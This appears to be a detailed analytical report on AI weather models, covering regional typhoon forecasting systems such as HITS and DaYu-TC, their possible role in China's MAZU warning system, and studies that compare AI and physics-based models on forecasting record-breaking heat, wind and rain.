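The Hybrid Intelligent Typhoon System (HITS), which the group described in March 2026, makes its own forecast on a grid of 0.1 degrees, or about 10 km. Niu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Driven Regional Model for Skillful Medium Range Typhoon Prediction*, write each step as

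*X*(*t* + 6) = *f*(*X*(*t* − 6), *X*(*t*), *G*(*t* + 6))

where *X* is the detailed regional weather, *t* the time in hours, *f* the network and *G* the global forecast from AIFS. The network thus combines two recent states of the region with AIFS's large-scale weather for the time it is about to predict. It then uses its own output for the next step, and 20 steps make a five-day forecast.

The researchers compared HITS with ISTM and with a version of HITS that received no global forecast. The version without the global forecast predicted rain better than ISTM for about the first 42 hours and worse after that. This suggests that a detailed starting state matters most in the first two days, while the large-scale winds matter more later. The full version of HITS, which uses both, did better than the other two.

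The best results came from a variant, HITS-LPIPS, with a different training loss. A point-by-point loss favours smooth forecasts over sharp ones that are slightly out of place. HITS-LPIPS therefore also passes the predicted and actual maps through a network designed to recognise images and compares the patterns it detects:

*L* = point-by-point error + 0.1 × difference in patterns

Training then penalizes a sharp but slightly misplaced rain band less, so the network should be less likely to blur it.

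The researchers trained HITS on data from 2018 to 2023, tuned it on data from 2024, and tested it on June to November 2025. They compared the forecasts for 27 typhoons with CMA's records of each storm's position and strength. Three days ahead, HITS-LPIPS had an intensity error 47.8 per cent lower than AIFS. Five days ahead, its average track error was about 300 km, similar to AIFS.

These results show a clear improvement over a global AI model, AIFS, but AIFS is weak at forecasting intensity. The paper doesn't compare HITS with HRES or with the group's own combination of AI and physics, which had already cut FuXi's three-day intensity error by about 60 per cent in the previous season. HITS may need much less computing power than the combined model without being more accurate. It also starts from SHTM's analysis, so it still depends on a weather centre.

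HITS performed worst on the most dangerous storms. Even the best variant underestimated the winds of Super Typhoon Ragasa, which struck southern China in September 2025, by 10 to 15 metres per second. Huanqiu reported that an unnamed Chinese AI model had pinpointed Ragasa's landfall three days ahead, but an accurate location doesn't imply an accurate intensity. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that all the models they tested had limited skill once winds exceeded 50 metres per second or the central pressure fell below 940 hectopascals, which they attribute to the 9 km training data.

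Another of their results is easy to misread. They report that HITS-LPIPS had an average wind bias of only 0.04 metres per second. This figure doesn't compare the predicted winds with the real ones. It compares them with the wind that usually accompanies the predicted pressure, according to a formula fitted to past typhoons:

wind = 1.5466 × (1010 − pressure)^0.7827 + 7.2716

The formula gives a wind speed of 50 metres per second for a pressure of 940 hectopascals and 40 for 960. If a storm has the first pair of values but the forecast gives it the second, the forecast has no bias on this measure, even though its wind is 10 metres per second too low. The lack of bias shows that the predicted wind and pressure are consistent with each other.

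Results from a newer system suggest that regional AI models can compete with physics-based ones in forecasting intensity. *DaYu-TC* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which pairs a global AI model with a regional one in a design similar to that of HITS. In tests on 16 typhoons from 2023, its three-day forecasts had average errors 12 per cent lower than those of HRES for wind and 26 per cent lower for pressure. It beat HRES on pressure at every lead time from 12 hours to five days, but on wind only from two to four days. Results varied widely between storms, and HRES still predicted the wind better for 7 of the 16.

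The regional part of DaYu-TC also improved forecasts from three other global AI models without further training. A weather service could therefore keep the regional model when it changes its global one. Some of the developers work at CMA, but their paper does not connect DaYu-TC to MAZU.

### Which of these models MAZU uses

Sixth Tone reports that a model from Niu's team helps provide weather warnings for Djibouti's port, but doesn't name the model. It can't be the published version of SHTM, ISTM or HITS, because none of them covers Djibouti. The areas that SHTM and HITS cover compare with MAZU's eight deployments as follows.

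| Country | Covered by SHTM | Covered by HITS |
|---|---|---|
| Mongolia | Yes | Yes |
| Nepal | Yes | Yes |
| Sri Lanka | Yes | Partly |
| Pakistan | Yes | No |
| Solomon Islands | No | No |
| Djibouti | No | No |
| Ethiopia | No | No |
| Jordan | No | No |

The western edge of HITS's area, at 80°E, runs through Sri Lanka and leaves the capital, Colombo, just outside. The only two countries that HITS covers completely, Mongolia and Nepal, are landlocked. The published typhoon scores cover only the north-west Pacific, so they are of little use for judging forecasts of cyclones near Sri Lanka or the Solomon Islands.

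The port may use a model that Niu's group adapted for Africa. Meteorological Technology International reports that MAZU-Urban, the system the China Meteorological Administration (CMA) donated to Djibouti, includes a regional model for Africa developed in Shanghai. It calls this a numerical model, which normally means a physics-based one. According to Jiefang Daily's *Shanghai-developed weather early-warning system expands overseas application* (2026), the upgrade for Djibouti refines the forecast grid from 9 km to 3 km, and Niu's group used the same two spacings for SHTM. But these spacings are common, and CMA did not name the forecasting model when it announced the upgrade.

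The port system also uses Fengqing, according to the Belt and Road Portal, a Chinese government website. Niu's group did not build Fengqing. The two accounts could both be correct if Fengqing supplies the large-scale forecast and a regional model adds local detail, but no one has confirmed this.

Shanghai has also worked on a typhoon version of MAZU. In September 2025 the Shanghai Meteorological Service presented *Preliminary Construction of Multi-Hazard Early Warning Agent for Typhoon (MAZU-TC)* at a meeting in Nanning. There is no evidence that MAZU-TC uses HITS, though it would be an obvious component, or that any foreign weather service has received it. MAZU-Urban has already had some use in typhoons. When Typhoon Wipha threatened Macao in July 2025, the system combined forecasts with local disaster standards to predict the storm's effects, according to China Daily's *Chinese solution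 provides 'early warnings for all'*.

### The regional model for Africa

CMA has published no accuracy scores for the African model. The best evidence is a pair of forecasts from MAZU-Urban. The Fujian Provincial Government (2026) reports that in March the system successfully predicted rain over Kampala, Uganda, and winds on Lake Victoria, and that Uganda's weather service sent a letter of thanks. The report doesn't specify which model made the forecasts. One of Kampala's rainy seasons starts in March, so a correct forecast of rain is not very surprising. A season of forecasts, including false alarms, would be better evidence.

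A finer grid can help in Africa even where weather stations are scarce. Mountains and coastlines don't move, and satellites have mapped them precisely, so a 3 km model can calculate how a known wind flows around a ridge. It can also represent the sea breeze, which forms because land warms faster than water during the day. These effects matter at a port, where the wind at the cranes may differ from the wind in the shipping channel.

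Thunderstorm forecasts benefit less, because a storm's position depends on small differences in temperature and moisture that are missing from the model's starting state if nobody has measured them. A 3 km model will still produce realistic-looking storms, but they may be in the wrong valley, and users may mistake the map's finer detail for accuracy.

Forecasters could measure the benefit by comparing the 9 km and 3 km forecasts for Djibouti with wind measurements at the port. If the finer forecasts have smaller errors on most days, the extra computing is worthwhile. The upgrade adds monitoring equipment and should enter service by the end of 2026, so a full season of measurements could be available by late 2027.

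### Sudden turns

Average track errors can hide poor forecasts of unusual storms. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts from Huawei's AI model, Pangu-Weather, with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for 104 typhoons from 2020 to 2024, grouped by the shape of their tracks. Both sets of forecasts started from ECMWF's analysis.

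| Type of track | Number of storms | Pangu-Weather's average error relative to ECMWF's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 13.5% smaller |
| Sudden turn | 14 | 9.4% larger |
| Loop | 7 | 32.9% smaller |

For storms that turned suddenly, Pangu-Weather's error reached 400 km after five days, compared with 354 km for ECMWF. One such storm, Typhoon Khanun in 2023, made two sharp turns within five days near Japan's Ryukyu Islands. Two other AI models, FengWu and FuXi, gave similar results.

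Xu and colleagues suggest that AI models struggle when large-scale winds are weak because the storm's own structure, which the models represent poorly, then has more influence on its path. This is plausible, but their evidence is confusing. They associate the strongest large-scale steering with the storms that ECMWF predicted better, which is the opposite of what the explanation requires. Loops are also rare, and Pangu-Weather did best on those, so rarity alone can't explain the errors. With only 14 sudden turns and 7 loops, a few storms could have changed either result.

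A 46 km difference may seem small next to a total error of 400 km. Both models had large errors for these storms, so a warning service would do better to show the range of possible tracks than to choose one model's track.

### Storms stronger than the training examples

Niu and colleagues describe an experiment that tested how much an AI model depends on past examples. Y. Qiang Sun and others removed strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, a global AI model. They then had it forecast Hurricane Lee, a 2023 storm that reached Category 5, the highest on the American scale. The model greatly underestimated the storm's strength.

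Niu's group found the same effect in a simpler task. They trained a version of ISTM's first network on data without typhoons, then gave it the coarse ERA5 data for Typhoon Yagi. The strongest wind was 25.5 metres per second in ERA5 and 43.5 in the detailed reanalysis. The network estimated 26.7, recovering only about 7 per cent of the difference. It had learned to sharpen ordinary weather but not to make the much larger correction that a typhoon's core needs.

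Hou and colleagues report that Sun's team also found that AI models can learn from intense cyclones in one ocean basin and predict them in another, even if the training data for the second basin contain none. A global model can therefore use what it learns from Pacific storms to help forecast strong cyclones in places where they are rare, such as the Gulf of Aden. A regional model trained on only a few years of data from one part of the world has fewer storms to learn from.

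Rapid intensification, when a storm's maximum wind rises by more than 15 metres per second in 24 hours, is also difficult to forecast. It can turn a moderate storm into a severe one overnight. China's National Meteorological Center has installed a separate model for this, according to *China deploys first 24-hour rapid intensification forecast model for typhoons* (2026), an announcement by SIAT, the Shenzhen institute that built the model. SIAT says the model significantly improves forecasts. MAZU's users would benefit from such a model, but the announcement is about forecasting in China.

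### Ensemble forecasts of cyclones

Most of the models above give a single forecast. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues from the French institute INRIA and the insurer AXA compared three AI models that produce ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The AI models were GenCast and FGN from Google DeepMind and FourCastNet 3 from Nvidia. The comparison covered 178 cyclones around the world, 125 from 2021 to 2023 and 53 from 2025.

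Other studies often average the tracks in an ensemble and measure the error of the average. This can mislead. If half the forecasts take a storm north of an island and half take it south, the average track goes straight over the island, where none of the forecasts put the storm. Chalumeau's team instead turned each set of predicted positions into a map of probability and looked up the value at the storm's real position:

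score = −average of log *p*(real position)

A lower score means the ensemble gave a higher probability to what happened. In 2025, FGN scored 12.13 and ECMWF's ensemble scored 13.06. If the score uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the difference of 0.93 means FGN typically gave the right place about 2.5 times as much probability. FGN scored better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms that enough forecasts had detected, and GenCast did so for 78 per cent.

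FGN and GenCast both underestimated storms' peak winds in the first part of the forecast, while the winds in ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10 per cent of the reference on average. The developers had further trained both AI models on ECMWF's operational data, which contain stronger storms than ERA5, but the models' winds remained closer to ERA5's. The models reproduced the way wind rises as pressure falls, so their storms were physically realistic apart from being too weak.

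The test covered only cyclones that formed, so it doesn't show how often each model predicts a storm that never appears. A warning service needs to know this, because people who have evacuated for nothing may stay at home the next time. Chalumeau's team also cites another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics-based ensemble beat the AI ensembles on tracks, so the advantage doesn't extend to all AI models.

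Google DeepMind's cyclone forecasts have also done well in live use in the Atlantic. HITS and DeepMind's model have not been tested on the same storms, so their scores can't show which is better. Starting a forecast is also easier in the Atlantic, because American aircraft fly into hurricanes to measure their wind and pressure. Forecasters in Sri Lanka and the Solomon Islands depend much more on satellites. CMA has not published a season of MAZU's cyclone forecasts for either country.

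## Can AI models forecast weather without precedent?

The trouble that AI models have with the strongest typhoons is part of a wider problem. A neural network learns from past weather, and a new record is a value never seen before in that place and season. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an early demonstration from 2019, in which two researchers trained a network on a simple chaotic system. The network imitated the system almost perfectly after seeing all of its behaviour, but when they left part of that behaviour out of the training data, it did very badly on the missing part.

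CMA's chief engineer, Pan Jinjun, said in July 2026 that AI models had already shown they could forecast typhoons and other hazardous weather well, Liu reported. But he said the models had few samples of extreme weather to learn from and had to become more reliable before weather services could fully trust them.

Most extreme weather doesn't break records. A heatwave among the hottest 5 per cent has many precedents in 40 years of data, and AI models often forecast such events as well as physics-based models, or better. Messori's team reviewed 73 studies that compared the two kinds of model on extreme weather, and only a handful dealt explicitly with records.

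### A test on a quarter of a million records

The largest of these studies, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science Advances* in April 2026. The study used the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2017, the period used to train most of the tested AI models, to find the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in each calendar month for each land cell outside Antarctica. Any value in 2018 or 2020 beyond these limits counted as a record, so an unusually mild January day could be a heat record.

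In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. That is about one heat record in every 1,100 values. In a stable climate the rate would be closer to one in 4,700, because each new value would have to exceed roughly 4,700 earlier ones for the same month. The records are not all separate weather events, since a single heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells and on several days.

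The researchers compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, FuXi and a third AI model, GraphCast from Google DeepMind. Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models predicted wind better. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times. The gap was widest in the first days and narrowed after day 5. The researchers found the same pattern in 2018, and in different seasons and climate zones.

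The AI models consistently forecast temperatures that were too low for heat records and too high for cold records. In two-day forecasts, their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely limited to the most extreme values in their training data for that place. HRES's errors hardly changed with the margin for cold records and grew only mildly for heat and wind records. The AI models also predicted too few records and tended to miss the same ones, perhaps because they were all trained on ERA5.

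Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models had a structural problem with extrapolation and that weather services should keep running physics-based models alongside them. Erich Fischer, one of the team, called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly, according to Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. Scientists outside the team told Tandon that the study was valuable but that it tested an older generation of AI models that give a single forecast, and left out rain. The researchers excluded rain because ERA5's rainfall figures have large regional biases.

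The study closely fits the wording of Sixth Tone's caveat about record-breaking weather.

### Why a forecast of the average falls short

Critics of the study argue that underprediction does not prove there is a limit to how extreme the models' forecasts can be. The three AI models were trained to minimise the average size or square of their errors, so their forecasts tend towards the middle of the possible outcomes. Even a sound forecast of this kind will underpredict when a record is broken.

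Suppose that everything forecasters can know today leaves tomorrow's temperature uncertain, with a mean of 39°C, a standard deviation of 1°C and the usual bell-shaped distribution. The old record is 40°C. The best single forecast is 39°C. The temperature passes 40°C on 16 per cent of such days, and on those days it averages

39 + 0.242 / 0.159 ≈ 40.5°C

where 0.242 is the height of the standard bell curve one standard deviation above the mean, and 0.159 is the area beyond that point. The forecast is therefore 1.5 degrees too low on average when a record falls. On the other 84 per cent of days it is about 0.3 degrees too high, and the two errors cancel out.

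The shortfall also grows with the margin of the record:

| Days counted | Share of all days | Average temperature | Shortfall of the 39°C forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40°C | 16% | 40.5°C | 1.5°C |
| Above 41°C | 2.3% | 41.4°C | 2.4°C |
| Above 42°C | 0.13% | 42.3°C | 3.3°C |

The shortfall grows almost linearly, by about 0.9 degrees for each extra degree. A perfect forecast of the average can therefore produce the pattern that Zhang's team interpreted as a ceiling.

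*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effect occurs even when outcomes don't follow a bell curve. The average of the outcomes above a threshold is higher than the average of all outcomes, because the overall average also includes the lower ones. Raising the threshold removes the mildest of the remaining outcomes, so the gap either widens or stays the same. The proof applies to one forecast situation at a time, but a real test mixes many, so its curve need not follow this pattern exactly.

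At longer lead times, the average moves closer to normal weather, and predicted records can almost disappear. Van Velthoven and colleagues counted 38 wind records in FuXi's ten-day forecasts for 2020 and 4,681 in HRES's, compared with 2,676 in ERA5.

This argument explains why the AI models fell short, but not why HRES came closer. HRES is a single run of a physical model, so it resembles one random draw from the possible outcomes. In the example, random draws would pass 40°C on 16 per cent of days, but not on the same days as the real temperature. On days when a record fell, the draws would still average 39°C, and their scatter would raise the root mean square error to 1.9 degrees, compared with 1.6 for the constant forecast of 39°C. HRES must therefore have contained more information about the coming extremes, predicted too many of them, or benefited from the scoring.

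### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on days when a record fell rewards exaggeration, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. In the example, someone who predicts 40.5°C every day has a typical error of 0.4 degrees on record days, far smaller than that of the honest forecast of 39°C. But that person predicts a record every day and is wrong 84 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and tried to avoid it in three ways:

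- They reported errors over all days as well, where a model that constantly exaggerated would do badly.
- They measured precision, the share of predicted records that happened, and recall, the share of actual records that the model predicted. To allow for cautious models, they shifted each model's forecasts up and down in steps and compared the whole range of results. HRES still did better than the AI models.
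- They looked at cases in which both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast had predicted a record, whatever happened afterwards. HRES again had smaller errors, though on far fewer cases.

These are serious precautions, and the second answers much of the objection about averages, since it lets a cautious model raise its forecasts. But other reasonable scores rank the models differently. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a later paper co-written by the study's lead author, Zhongwei Zhang, shows this. It compares HRES with operational versions of Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora on the records of 2022. The team started all four models from the same ECMWF analyses and checked their forecasts against those analyses.

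When the team counted only days with records, HRES generally performed best, as before. On a score that also penalises false alarms, HRES came last at longer lead times. That score has its own bias, because it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. A third score, which measures how informative a forecast is after its systematic errors are removed, gave mixed results.

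The paper's miss rates and false-alarm ratios show what lies behind these rankings. For every 100 records that occurred, over lead times from one to ten days, they imply roughly these numbers:

| Model | Heat records predicted | False alarms for heat | Wind records predicted | False alarms for wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 99 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 10 | 5 |
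| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 4 | 14 |

HRES predicted about 152 heat records for every 100 that happened, so some of its success with heat came from predicting too many. Its threat score, which counts misses and false alarms equally, works out at 0.27, only slightly better than Aurora's 0.24. Overprediction can't explain its lead for wind, where HRES predicted about the right number of records and still caught nearly four times as many as the best AI model. Its threat score for wind was 0.23, against 0.09 for Aurora.

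Based on this table, a weather service worried about missing a deadly heatwave would choose HRES, while one whose public has lost patience with false alarms might choose Aurora.

### Two versions of the truth

Zhang's team scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis. This is common practice because it gives each model a target that matches its design. But the two targets contain very different records. ERA5 has a grid of about 31 km and uses an old version of ECMWF's model, while the operational analysis has a grid of about 9 km and shows more detail over mountains and coasts. For 2022, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the operational analysis, with only 317,268 in both.

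Van Velthoven's team returned to the forecasts for 2020 and changed the target while keeping everything else fixed. They selected records from ERA5 and calculated the typical error of two-day forecasts against each dataset in turn:

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 | Heat, against the operational analysis | Wind, against ERA5 | Wind, against the operational analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27°C | 0.87°C | 1.35 m/s | 1.16 m/s |
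| GraphCast | 1.42°C | 1.40°C | 1.59 m/s | 1.51 m/s |
| FuXi | 1.42°C | 1.49°C | 1.50 m/s | 1.43 m/s |

For heat, which model is more accurate depends on the data used to score the forecasts. When HRES is scored against the operational analysis and GraphCast against ERA5, HRES is more accurate, as in the original study, with an error of 0.87 degrees compared with GraphCast's 1.42. When both are scored against ERA5, GraphCast is much more accurate. Zhang's team also scored every model against the operational analysis, but this favours HRES, whose own system produces that analysis.

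The original test therefore doesn't settle which model predicts record temperatures better. The result for wind is more robust, because HRES had the smaller error on observed wind records when measured against both datasets. However, when GraphCast and HRES had both predicted a wind record, GraphCast was closer to ERA5.

### Useful information in forecasts that are too low

Forecasts that are regularly too low can still be useful to someone who knows what temperatures have followed them in the past. Suppose that when a model has forecast 38°C for a town, the temperature has passed 40°C one time in five. A forecaster who sees a new forecast of 38°C can then warn of a 20 per cent chance of passing 40°C, although the model's output shows nothing unusual.

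Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, turned this idea into a test in June. For each place, variable and lead time, a program looked at all the forecasts of 2020 and what followed them. From these pairs it converted each single value into a set of probabilities, under the condition that a higher forecast must never lead to lower expectations. The researchers then scored the probabilities with a version of the CRPS that counts only the range beyond the record:

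score = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − *o*(*z*))² d*z*, from the record *r* upwards

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the value will be *z* or less, and *o*(*z*) is 1 if the actual value was *z* or less and 0 if it was higher. A lower score is better. The score penalises a forecast that gave too little probability to a value that broke the record. It also penalises probability beyond the record on a day when no record was broken, which discourages exaggeration.

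On this measure, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, every type of monthly record and every lead time from one to ten days. The variables included air pressure and 24-hour rainfall, which Zhang's study did not include. GraphCast had the best rainfall scores throughout, by a particularly clear margin in the first days.

The rainfall result is the most relevant to MAZU, but it has weaknesses. The team used a 1.5-degree grid, and Sri Lanka is smaller than three of its cells. A storm that floods one valley hardly shows up in a cell's average. The forecasts were scored against ERA5, which GraphCast was trained to reproduce and whose rainfall is unreliable. The result is also an upper limit, hence the word "potential" in the score's name, because the program set the probabilities with the same data it then scored. When the researchers instead used earlier years to convert the Pangu-Weather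 and HRES forecasts into probabilities, the ranking largely held for ordinary extremes, but the scores generally fell further below the ideal at more extreme thresholds.

The October paper by Biegert and colleagues was more cautious. It evaluated operational versions of the models against ECMWF's analysis and found that forecasts from HRES and the AI models contained roughly the same amount of information about record-breaking weather. The models differed mainly in how well the size and frequency of their predicted extremes matched reality.

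### Ensembles and record heat

An AI model that produces an ensemble makes several forecasts instead of one, so some can break the record while others don't. But *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reports that Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke suspected such models would also struggle to extrapolate. Ensemble models are trained on much the same data as models that produce a single forecast.

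Wessel and colleagues tested this on the heat records of 2022. They compared ECMWF's physics-based IFS ensemble with two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, which are operational versions of FGN and GenCast. All of them started from ECMWF's operational analyses. At lead times from half a day to five days, the share of records that lay above every member of the ensemble was:

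- 39 to 45 per cent for the IFS ensemble
- 11 to 21 per cent for WeatherGen
- 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2
- 9 to 16 per cent for the IFS ensemble after a standard statistical correction

Even a perfect ensemble would miss some records in this way. In the example with a mean of 39°C, the real temperature would be higher than all 50 members one time in 51, or on about 2 per cent of days. Nearly all of those would be record days. Since records occur on 16 per cent of days, the ensemble would miss about 2/16, or 12 per cent, of them. WeatherNext 2's figures are therefore close to the best possible in a situation like this.

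The statistical correction, trained on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, shifts the IFS ensemble and changes its spread. It closed the gap in missed records, which suggests that the physics-based forecasts did pick up the coming heat but were too narrow and too cool near the ground. But the corrected ensemble then predicted too many records. To weigh both faults, the researchers used the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a record and 0 for none. A forecast of 30 per cent scores 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it doesn't. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for records was 24 per cent better than the raw IFS ensemble's, WeatherGen's was 21 per cent better, and the corrected IFS ensemble's was 14 per cent better.

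Here too, the results depend on the data used to check the forecasts. Against ERA5, the AI ensembles lost most of their advantage, and at some lead times the IFS ensemble had the better Brier score. Wessel's team therefore checked the forecasts against temperature readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was again ahead, by 10 per cent at three days and 19 per cent at three and a half days. But half of all heat records at the stations were above the raw forecasts of every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the IFS ensemble.

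The AI ensembles' advantage was largest in Asia and smallest in Africa and in the southern part of the Southern Hemisphere. The study covers only one year and one variable, temperature, which varies smoothly from place to place and is therefore easier to forecast and to test than rain or gusts. ECMWF has also refined its ensemble's grid since 2022.

### Records broken by a wide margin

A record that falls by a tenth of a degree hardly takes a model beyond its experience. Van Velthoven's team therefore sorted the records of 2022 by depth:

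*d* = (*x* − *r*) / *s*

where *x* is the new value, *r* the old record for that month and *s* the usual variation of the monthly maximum from year to year. If the old record is 40°C and *s* is 1.5 degrees, a temperature of 43°C has a depth of 2. The researchers compared four AI ensembles with the IFS ensemble on a 1.5-degree grid: WeatherNext 2, two research models called ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast, and a small version of GenCast.

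For heat, the AI ensembles' lead over the IFS ensemble grew with depth. Their two-day forecasts scored 18 to 34 per cent better at the old record and 55 to 62 per cent better at a depth of 2. A ceiling would have made the lead shrink. The figures at a depth of 2 are weak evidence, though, because only 28 combinations of place and time reached that depth, and some of them belonged to the same heatwave.

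About 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's gain at the old record came from cases in which no record fell and it gave a lower probability of one. On the actual heat records it was slightly worse than the IFS ensemble, and at a depth of 2 it was 18 per cent worse by a score that covers the whole forecast. The IFS ensemble had predicted records of that depth eight times as often as they occurred in ERA5. Avoiding false alarms is a real skill, but people who hear that AI predicts record heat better will probably think it is better at forecasting the records that occur.

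The evidence for the AI ensembles is stronger for cold records. At a depth of 2, all four did better than the IFS ensemble on the records that were actually broken, and beyond that depth WeatherNext 2's error was about half the IFS ensemble's.

For wind, the advantage shrank as records became deeper and lead times longer. In two-day forecasts at the old record, three of the AI ensembles were 16 to 19 per cent better than the IFS ensemble. In ten-day forecasts at a depth of 2, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 5 per cent worse than the IFS ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better. The small GenCast model was worse throughout, by 29 per cent in two-day forecasts at the old record. The test used twice-daily winds averaged over large cells, so it did not measure how well the models forecast damaging gusts.

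Messori and colleagues concluded in November that physics-based models still have the advantage in forecasting records. Their review covered only peer-reviewed journal studies, so it left out the October results on ensembles. They mention contrasting results elsewhere and say that journals contain few independent tests of AI ensembles. The two positions are largely compatible, because AI models that give a single forecast do underestimate records, while the best AI ensembles now at least match ECMWF's for record heat and cold. Results for record wind are still disputed.

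### Dubai and other record rain

In April 2024 a storm flooded the desert city of Dubai. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how GraphCast and FuXi had forecast it. In the ERA5 weather dataset, rain over a 100 km by 100 km square around the city peaked at 60 millimetres in 12 hours, while the highest value there in the models' training data was 33 millimetres.

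GraphCast predicted 55 millimetres five days ahead and about 41 millimetres eight days ahead, both above the old maximum. FuXi predicted the right time and place, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 millimetres. Two models trained on much the same data can give very different forecasts of the same record event.

Sun's team suggests that a network could predict such an event either by extrapolating from weaker storms in the same place or by applying what it had learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which the researchers call translocation. The experiment in which researchers removed strong cyclones from a model's training data led to the same idea. For Dubai, the evidence favours translocation. The training data contained many storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north with at least as much rain. The team also traced which parts of the input map influenced GraphCast's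 rainfall forecast for Dubai. Nearby conditions mattered most, but conditions from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific also had an influence. These findings show that GraphCast could have learned from distant storms, but proving that it did would require retraining the model without those storms, which the team considered too expensive.

The researchers found no sign of extrapolation. GraphCast did poorly on the five heaviest rainstorms of this type in the Northern Hemisphere from 2020 to 2023, each with more than 90 millimetres in 12 hours. There were few or no stronger storms anywhere for it to learn from.

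This result changes how to interpret all the tests above, because they define records locally. A temperature of 40°C was a record in London in July 2022, but it appears thousands of times in a global model's training data from other places. Most local records therefore test whether a model can apply what it learned in other places, and only a few test whether it can forecast conditions beyond any in its training data. Applying what it learned elsewhere may be harder in the tropics or in unusual terrain, because the model has fewer comparable places to learn from.

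ECMWF's physics-based model also predicted the Dubai storm fairly accurately, as Sun's team notes. ECMWF later ran an early version of its AI ensemble on the same storm. From 12 April, four days before the peak, the AI ensemble's average rainfall for Dubai was similar to that of the physics-based ensemble. Its earlier forecasts predicted less rain.

Studies of heavy rain in Asia are less encouraging for AI. In July 2021 a storm in the Chinese province of Henan broke the national record for rain in one hour. Messori and colleagues report that GraphCast placed the rain more accurately than HRES but underestimated the total by more, even in forecasts started as the rain began. *MAUSAM* (2025), a comparison of AI models with Indian rainfall measurements, found that during the monsoon all of them predicted days with more than 50 millimetres too rarely and days with light or moderate rain too often.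 Days with more than 50 millimetres are not records, so the models underpredict heavy rain even when it is well within the range of their training data. Dandan Chen (2026), a scientist at CMA's research academy, similarly writes in *Bridging Global AI Models and Local Extremes* that GraphCast blurs rainfall and underestimates local extremes.

Global physics-based models also have trouble with rain. Before Hong Kong's exceptional downpours in August 2025, physics-based and AI models both showed the band of rain along the coast up to a week ahead, according to *A historical record of four black rainstorm episodes in Hong Kong, China* (2025). But ECMWF's physics-based model predicted far too little rain near the city, less than 100 millimetres a day and mostly 50 to 70. So an AI model that underestimates record rain may still be no worse than a physics-based one.

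### What this means for MAZU's forecasts

None of these studies tested a MAZU model. The best guide is how closely the tested models resemble the ones that MAZU's users see.

| CMA model | Form of forecast | Closest model in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fengqing, on the cloud platform | Single | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi |
| Fengqing ensemble, no known use in MAZU | Ensemble | WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen |
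| CMA-GFS, on the cloud platform | Single, physics-based | HRES |
| Fenglei, for the next hours | Single or ensemble | None |
| Fengshun, for weeks ahead | Ensemble | None |

Fengqing resembles GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi in its grid and the length of its training data, so it probably underestimates records as they do, though CMA hasn't published a test of this. Version 1.5 gives extra weight to hazardous areas, which may reduce the underestimation, but CMA hasn't published the counts of misses and false alarms that would show whether it does. The AI models that did well on record heat were all ensembles, so the most promising improvement would be to give MAZU's users the Fengqing ensemble. The ensemble would still need a separate test on records, because its published scores are averages over all weather.

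The cloud platform offers one safeguard by letting forecasters compare Fengqing with CMA-GFS, the physics-based model. If CMA-GFS predicts a record and Fengqing stops just short of it, the lower forecast isn't reassuring, because an AI forecast of the average of possible outcomes would fall short even when a record was quite possible. But good results for HRES, a different physics-based model, don't show that CMA-GFS predicts records well.

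CMA could also combine AI and physics-based models. Messori and colleagues describe a study in which researchers steered the large-scale winds of CMA-GFS towards those of FuXi, much as Niu's group did with its typhoon model. The combined model kept the stronger rain and cyclones of the physics-based model and gained FuXi's better placement of weather systems. In another study, of the floods in northern China in July 2023, researchers fed Pangu-Weather's forecasts into a regional physics-based model. This gave useful predictions, 8.5 days ahead, of where more than 400 millimetres of rain would fall, compared with 3 days ahead when an American global model supplied the large-scale weather. Neither study shows that MAZU uses such a system.

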